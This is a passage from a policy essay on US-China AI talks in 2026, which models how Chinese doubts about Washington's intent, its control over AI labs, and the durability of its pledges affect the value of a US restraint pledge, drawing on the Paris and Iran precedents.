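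Bessent expected talks within four to eight weeks, but they took about four months to happen. On 24 September a Commerce Ministry spokesman announced that the two countries had held their first AI dialogue under their trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). Vice-Premier He Lifeng and Bessent led the dialogue, Taiwan's United Daily News reported. Diplomats and security officials had handled the 2024 Geneva talks. AI was now on the same agenda as tariffs, which made it easier for either side to trade a concession on one for a concession on the other.

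During Xi's visit to Washington that week, the governments agreed to set up an AI dialogue and a communication channel for AI incidents, with another round in November (Xinhua, *Urgent*, 2026). The White House called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred term (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). *World Weekly* called the incident channel an important breakthrough and quoted Kevin Rudd of the Asia Society, who understood that the channel was already running. But The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* still described it in November as an idea that the leaders would try to bring closer to completion. An investor asked in that article what would count as an "incident" and who would answer at each end.

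Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent said they had agreed that humans must take part in any decision to launch a major military operation, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. This goes beyond nuclear weapons, as Sun had hoped. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* noted that the agreement appeared in no written statement after the talks. In Xinhua's looser version, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi said that the countries should work together to "ensure that AI remains under human control".

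Trump also told NBC that he and Xi agreed on the value of some minimum limits on AI. 張 (2026), *APEC｜特朗普：有與習主席討論AI 雙方一致認為設部份限制是好事* ("Trump says he discussed AI with President Xi"), reports that when asked what the minimum was, Trump said they had not discussed definitions. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor the understanding on military AI.

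United Daily News reported that the next AI dialogue would take place on 27 November, but it is unclear whether it did. Before Shenzhen, Bessent had said that the talks should cover how to test advanced models before release, how to keep human judgement in control, and how the two sides should warn each other of serious incidents (Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*). The official agenda looked much like the specialists' proposals from May, though nothing shows that they influenced it. None of the announced items would have required Washington to slow an American lab.

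### Fear of a slowdown that works

By December some Chinese scholars worried that America might restrain its labs after all. They feared that Trump's permissive approach to AI was losing support in Washington, according to an Economist article that Hindustan Times carried early that month. If American politicians slowed their own labs, the scholars expected those politicians to slow Chinese companies too, because otherwise opponents would accuse them of handing China a victory. The likely method was to cut China off from foreign chips and the tools to make them.

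Anyone who fears that Congress will slow the labs must think it has the power to do so, which rules out the strong form of the view that the government is too weak to control capital. This fear is easier to reconcile with the view that companies have captured Washington, if their hold depends on who wins elections. The view that the government and companies share a strategy explains the limits on China but not those on American labs.

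An article in Geopolitechs made part of this argument in May. It said that if Washington required reviews of powerful models before release, American companies would slow down and Chinese rivals would catch up faster. Washington would then press China to adopt similar reviews, so that America was not "the only side hitting the brakes". By December the scholars thought American restraint was more likely, and they expected Washington to impose a slowdown on China by denying it chips. They doubted that the two governments trusted each other enough to agree on ambitious new rules.

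American politics gave them some reason for concern. On 16 November, the Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips, including chips in foreign data centres that Chinese companies rent. Later that month Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, called for Congress to "rein in frontier AI labs" and pause advanced AI development, though one representative's demand is far from becoming law.

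The Economist doesn't name its scholars or say how many there were. A talk that the scholar Shen Yi gave in Chinese after the midterms lends their view some support. He too described investors who feared what Congress might do, but he was less certain than they were that Congress would succeed.

The scholars also saw China as mostly "collateral damage" in an American fight over technology companies and Trump's alleged corruption, and did not think hostility to China was the main cause of their problem. Li Yong and other critics of the September slowdown pledges had described an American effort to serve capital or hold China back. Both groups may be partly right, because politicians who care mainly about American jobs could still support chip controls written by colleagues who care mainly about China.

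### The Great AI Bubble

Chinese internet users found the backlash funny. Days after the midterm elections of 3 November, a fake Associated Press report spread on WeChat. In it, the Democrats urged officials to "thoroughly study and grasp the important spirit" of their party's plans for technology monopolies. The Straits Times' *When China laughs at the US' AI boom* (2026) explains that the joke imitates Communist Party prose. "Data centres are for computing, not speculation," the Democrats declared, in an adaptation of Xi's line about housing, and they announced "three red lines" on AI companies' debts, like those Beijing once set for property developers.

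A mock Maoist poster condemned the "Great AI Bubble" and a "Gang of Four" made up of Jensen Huang, Dario Amodei, Sam Altman and Elon Musk. It blamed them for "serious capitalist economic turmoil". On X, the commentator Cui Mao compared the AI boom to the Great Leap Forward, Mao's disastrous industrial campaign of 1958, with "backyard model training" in place of backyard steel furnaces.

The jokes show that some people enjoyed America's troubles and recognized the language of Chinese politics in them. They aren't evidence of what specialists believe, and they aren't based on a common theory of American AI. The poster mocks capitalists but also casts Trump as the leader who launched the campaign. In the fake news report, a political party disciplines capital as Beijing does, which is funny partly because it sounds so unlike America.

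The mockery was also a fairly safe way to laugh at China. Chinese data centres used less than 40 per cent of their computing capacity in 2025, according to the same article, and residents have fewer ways to oppose new ones than Americans do. American voters opposed data-centre development in 44 of the 45 local ballot measures with complete counts.

### Named and unnamed opinion

Named scholars are generally more polite about Washington than anonymous ones. In the summaries and essays from May and June, none of Xiao, Sun, Cai or CICIR argued that the American government could not control its labs. They were writing around the time of a summit that both governments wanted to succeed, so they may have stayed silent out of tact. Anonymous experts have less reason to be tactful, but readers can't check their expertise or tell whether two articles quote the same people.

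Private remarks deserve some extra weight when they contradict the official line and could hurt the speaker, as when Chinese analysts admit that their companies need American chips. Doubts about American regulation don't deserve that extra weight, because a Chinese scholar can safely express them in public. An analyst who speaks privately to a foreign journalist may also be trying to send a message.

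Language also affects the sample. The collection by Xiao and colleagues is in English and grew out of fourteen rounds of unofficial talks with the Brookings Institution, an American think tank. People who have taken part in such talks for years probably value dialogue more than the average Chinese specialist does. Lu also appeared with a Fudan scholar and a director at Alibaba's research institute on *Can AI Dialogue Rebuild Trust?* (2026), a podcast from CISS, the Tsinghua centre where Xiao and Sun work. The podcast's published topics include open-source AI and the risks of AI in military command, but not whether Washington can control its companies. The CGAIG article first appeared on WeChat, so it is better evidence of what Chinese specialists tell readers at home.

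Officials may be no more united than scholars. In May, Sheehan said he had heard different accounts from people who dealt with different parts of the Chinese bureaucracy. Some officials reportedly saw Anthropic's Mythos model as another cyber problem they could manage, while others seemed shaken and wanted to talk about it. If officials disagreed about one model, there is little reason to assume they all held the same theory of American capital.

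None of these works cites a survey of Chinese experts on Washington's control over American AI labs. A useful survey would have to ask about each of the three readings separately, because someone who thinks Congress is helpless and someone who thinks it is hostile to China would give the same answer to a single question about "trust in American regulation".

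## How far does this view lower the value of a US pledge?

Chinese officials would put a low value on an American pledge if they thought Washington couldn't make the labs obey, or if they thought it never meant to try. Different things would reassure them in each case.

### Won't deliver or can't deliver

The usual way to think about this difference is to treat international negotiation as a "two-level game", a term from the political scientist Robert Putnam's *Diplomacy and domestic politics* (1988). A leader bargains both with foreign governments and with the people at home whose support he needs, such as legislators, agencies, companies and unions, and a deal has to succeed with both groups.

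Putnam calls the domestic step ratification, a term he uses for much more than a Senate vote. If a government promises the International Monetary Fund to cut spending and the unions then refuse to cooperate, he would say that ratification has failed. A frontier lab could play the same role as the unions in an American promise to slow AI, because the US could not keep that promise if the lab went on training.

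He then distinguishes two ways a government can break a deal. Its defection is voluntary if it could keep its promise but prefers not to, and involuntary if it can't keep its promise because its own side won't support the deal.

Putnam's main example is Jimmy Carter's pledge at the 1978 Bonn summit to remove controls on US oil prices. Germany and Japan promised to stimulate their economies. Congress had blocked Carter's energy programme, so the other governments worried about whether he could deliver. They enacted their parts anyway, more than six months before he acted. In April 1979 he decided to lift the controls gradually, using powers he already had. Judging his promise by the deadlock in Congress would have been too pessimistic. Putnam thinks the deal worked partly because people inside each government already wanted the policy that foreigners were demanding.

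The weak-government reading predicts involuntary defection, and the joint-strategy reading predicts voluntary defection. Capture falls somewhere between them. If the companies have shaped what a president wants, he breaks the deal by choice, but he might choose differently if they had less influence.

Outsiders often can't tell whether a government chose to break a pledge or was unable to keep it. Putnam warns that a government that chose to break its pledge may claim it had no choice, for instance by blaming its legislature.

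### A pledge as a gamble

A small model shows how these doubts combine. Let p be the chance that the United States keeps a restraint pledge:

p = intent × control × survival

Intent is the chance that Washington means to keep the pledge. Control is the chance that it can make the labs comply, given that it wants to. Survival is the chance that the pledge outlasts the next change of government, given both intent and control. Survival is estimated separately because a new president can undo what a predecessor sincerely promised, as Trump did when he revoked Biden's AI order.

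Suppose that China must decide whether to restrain its own labs in return. If the United States keeps its pledge, China is better off by b than if it had carried on developing. If the United States breaks it, China has restrained itself alone and is worse off by c. Its expected gain is pb − (1 − p)c, which is positive only if

p > c / (b + c)

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a Chinese official puts intent at 0.7, control at 0.6 and survival at 0.7. Their product, p, is about 0.29. If b is 4 and c is 6, the threshold is 0.6, so China refuses.

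Suppose the official believed that Washington had complete control of the labs. This would raise p only to 0.49, which is still too low for a deal because he doubts Washington's intent and the pledge's survival. If he had no doubts about either but still put the probability of control at 0.6, p would be 0.6 and China would be indifferent.

In this example, doubt about control cuts the chance that the pledge is kept by two-fifths, from 0.49 to 0.29, without changing China's decision. But if the stakes were b = 6 and c = 4, the threshold would fall to 0.4, and doubt about control alone would be enough to make China reject the deal. The belief that American AI is beyond state control therefore does the most damage when China is otherwise close to accepting.

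The three readings can also produce similar discounts that reform would affect very differently. All the numbers in the table are invented, and survival is 0.7 throughout.

| Reading | Intent | Control | Chance the pledge is kept | The same chance with full control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak-government | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.19 | 0.63 |
| Captured-government | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.19 | 0.21 |
| Joint-strategy | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.06 | 0.07 |

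If the threshold is 0.6, a law giving Washington full control over the labs would persuade people who hold the weak-government reading, but almost no one else.

### How much trust does China need?

The threshold depends on what China thinks a race would cost it. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that a race to superintelligence is a "trust dilemma", in which each country would rather hold back as long as the other does too. In its illustration, each side gets 10 if both cooperate and 1 if both race. If only one races, the racer gets 2 and the other gets 0. (The paper's payoff table seems to print those last two numbers in the wrong order, since the lone cooperator has to do worst for the game to be a trust dilemma.)

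For a country with these payoffs, b is 8 (10 minus 2) and c is 1, so the threshold is one-ninth, or about 0.11. A pledge with a 0.29 chance of being kept is above that threshold, so a Chinese official could have a low opinion of American promises and still take the deal.

In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, China would do better to race even if the United States held back. Then b is negative, and China would refuse even if it trusted Washington completely.

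Jay Kimmel, a former American diplomat, wrote in ChinaTalk before the September 2026 summit that China seems to be racing for nuclear parity instead of negotiating limits while it is behind, and that this is the better parallel for AI. Chinese officials may see an AI pause in roughly the same way if they think it would freeze an American lead. If Kimmel is right, doubts about American control may be only a small part of why China would refuse a pause.

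### Catching cheats early

China could also accept the deal without trusting Washington more. If it could detect cheating early and restart its own programme, it would lose less by restraining itself alone. If early detection cuts that loss, c, from 6 to 1 while b stays at 4, the threshold falls to 0.2, which is below the original estimate of 0.29.

Verification also makes the dispute between the three readings less important. An inspector who finds a forbidden training run doesn't need to know whether the lab defied Washington or had its approval. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) argues more generally that states may refuse to limit their own AI if they can't trust others to do the same, so an agreement could depend on verification. If a president openly abandoned a pledge, a long notice period would help more than verification, since nobody would need an inspector to discover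 that.

Detection must also come in time. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause in which two countries stop improving their AI but keep adding chips, so their computing power doubles every six months. At the start of the pause, the country behind lags by six months and would need twelve months to catch a leader that had stopped. After two years, it would need only 5.7 months, because a country that cheated would have far more computing power.

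As that time shrinks, deterring a secret advance takes more monitoring. In Gan's example, monitoring becomes too expensive for the agreement to hold after about 19 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to almost 32 months, while doubling it rules out an agreement from the start. If both countries also commit to safety research that the other can verify, cooperation lasts about 25 months because it is worth more to each of them.

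These results come from an illustrative scenario and are not forecasts. They also mostly concern cheating by the country that is behind, whereas China would worry about cheating by the leader. For that case, Gan assumes a fixed response time of twelve months. If the response time also shrank as computing power grew, the agreement could fail sooner. In the simple model, c might start at 1 and climb back towards 6 during a long pause.

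China would also have to be able to resume quickly. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers agreements that rely on restrictions built into AI chips. A country that had secretly prepared a way around the restrictions could gain a lead while the other country was still working out how to unlock its own chips.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) allows for the possibility that states might spend billions of dollars to defeat verification. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) lists how to verify claims about AI systems among the open technical problems. It is therefore optimistic to assume that c would fall from 6 to 1.

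Inspection costs money and can also reveal secrets. Gan's model leaves out the loss of secrets, but Gan cites work by the political scientists Coe and Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because the transparency needed to prove compliance can threaten a country's security. Some Chinese experts had the same fear about white-box inspections. China may therefore resist the measure that would best make up for its distrust of American promises.

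### Paris and Iran

Chinese officials were discounting American promises long before any concerned AI. Trump announced in 2017 that the United States would leave the Paris climate agreement, Biden rejoined in 2021, and Trump announced a second exit in January 2025. According to the Lowy Institute, negotiators had designed the agreement to avoid a vote in the US Senate, which let a president join by executive order. They hoped that later presidents would stay in, but those presidents could leave just as easily.

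Chinese officials mostly complained that America was unreliable. In April 2021, Foreign Ministry spokesman Zhao Lijian said the first US withdrawal had held back progress toward the Paris Agreement's goals (Caixin Global, *China Criticizes U.S. on Climate as Xi Meets Merkel, Macron*, 2021). His colleague Hua Chunying compared the returning United States to "a truant getting back to class" (South China Morning Post). After the second withdrawal, China's climate envoy, Liu Zhenmin, said America's absence set "a very bad example" (E&E News, *China's top envoy blasts EU climate goals and Trump's 'bad example'*). Zhang Guoqing stressed the contrast between Trump and Biden in a China Daily commentary, *US again puts climate fight at a crossroads* (2025).

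Liu Yuanling (刘元玲) (2022), a scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, wrote *用什么电还是各州自己说了算* ("States still decide what power they use") after the US Supreme Court had limited the federal government's power to push states towards clean electricity. According to Liu, climate policy swings whenever the White House changes party. Republicans and a few Democrats block new laws, so Democratic presidents rely on executive powers, which states then challenge in court. Liu thought this would make American climate action less credible.

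Liu's article describes involuntary defection and gives capital only a small part in it. Coal companies appear as plaintiffs alongside the states. Someone convinced that capital rules Washington could easily have put them at the centre.

China nevertheless continued its own climate policy. In a March 2017 statement quoted by the Hoover Institution, its Foreign Ministry said that China would not change its targets, whatever other countries did. Zhang Haibin (张海滨) and colleagues, writing in a Peking University journal about a year and a half after Trump's first announcement, found that the announcement had done limited damage to the world's climate goals. Other countries seemed to be adapting to a process that Washington did not lead.

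In the model, we would expect this if c was close to zero. China probably had its own reasons to cut emissions, such as cleaner air, so it lost little by acting without America. An AI pause would be different if stopping alone meant falling behind.

The Iran nuclear deal of 2015 is a closer comparison because it was about security. When Trump left it in May 2018, China's Foreign Ministry said it regretted the decision and that everyone should implement the deal in good faith, according to Iran Watch's *Chinese Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Geng Shuang's at a Press Conference (Excerpts)* (2018). Its later statements were harsher. In 2019 its spokesman blamed "unilateral bullying", Newsweek Pakistan reported. China Daily's *China reiterates firm support for Iran nuclear deal* (2020) reported that the ministry accused America of renouncing its obligations and withdrawing from treaties.

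American forces attacked Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. Fu Cong, China's ambassador to the United Nations, said the United States had damaged its credibility as a participant in "any international negotiations", according to The Kathmandu Post's *China says US attack on Iran has damaged its credibility* (2025). CGTN's *Chinese envoy* (2025) reported his complaint that the strikes had disrupted talks Washington had started. When the United States and Israel attacked again in February 2026, Fu called it "shocking" that they had done so during negotiations, according to UN News' *Iran strikes 'squandered a chance for diplomacy'* (2026).

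The 2018 withdrawal showed that a US deal may not survive a change of president. The later attacks raise doubts about US intent, because the president ordered them while his own officials were negotiating. In neither case was the government unable to carry out its pledge. In these remarks, the Chinese officials blamed unilateralism and the use of force and did not mention companies or investors.

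A Chinese official can therefore discount an American pledge without a theory of American capital. Suppose that, after the US withdrawals from the Paris agreement and the Iran nuclear deal, he sees a 0.7 chance that Washington intends to keep a pledge and a 0.7 chance that the pledge survives. The chance of both is 0.49, before he considers the labs. But these public complaints are weak evidence of how much officials discount American promises in private, because criticizing Washington also makes Beijing look dependable. China also welcomed the US back to the Paris agreement in 2021 despite the earlier withdrawal.

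Whether a US pledge lasts also depends on what Washington has promised. Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, compared 44 American and Chinese documents in 2024, then added a note because Trump had revoked one of the most important. They still found considerable continuity between administrations, including chip controls, work on international standards and some willingness to talk to China. None of these requires an American lab to slow down, so they are weak evidence of how long a promise to slow down would last.

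### What the model leaves out

The worked example changes one factor at a time, but in practice the factors move together. An act of Congress would give Washington more control and be harder to undo than an executive order. If it raised control to 1 and survival to 0.9, p would be 0.63, above the original threshold of 0.6 even with intent still at 0.7.

More control could also make Washington look less sincere. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* points out that close cooperation between the US government and the leading labs can reinforce a belief in Beijing that the labs are becoming part of the American security state. If full control lowered intent from 0.7 to 0.4, p would be 0.28, slightly lower than at the start.

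Companies can also hold back without the state's help, as OpenAI and Anthropic did for a time in 2026. Suppose the government's pledge fails, but each of four labs still has a 0.7 chance of restraining itself, independently of the others. The chance that all four do so is 0.7⁴, or about 0.24. Counting this possibility raises the overall chance of American restraint from 0.29 to about 0.46. It doesn't rise further because a single lab that carries on can undermine the restraint of the other three.

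Washington must also judge how much Beijing's pledges are worth. In 2015 the two governments promised not to use hacking to steal trade secrets for commercial advantage, a pledge Kimmel calls short-lived and unenforceable. According to the Asia Society analysis, China's foreign and commerce ministries can't direct the military, security and industrial bodies that would have to carry out an AI agreement. China's promises therefore also raise doubts about state control, even though the Party claims to stand above capital.

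Some of the doubt Chinese negotiators express may be tactical. Putnam observes that a negotiator can gain by pleading weakness at home, and that the other side may respond by demanding that he secure enough domestic support before talks begin. The Chinese experts who told Americans in May 2026 to strengthen their own rules first were making much the same demand. They may have meant it, but a negotiator who expected Washington to keep its pledge could also call it worthless to get inspections or chips on top of the pledge. An observer couldn't distinguish real doubt from this tactic by the negotiator's words alone. If Congress passed a strict law and Beijing moved on to another objection, doubt about American control was probably never the main obstacle.
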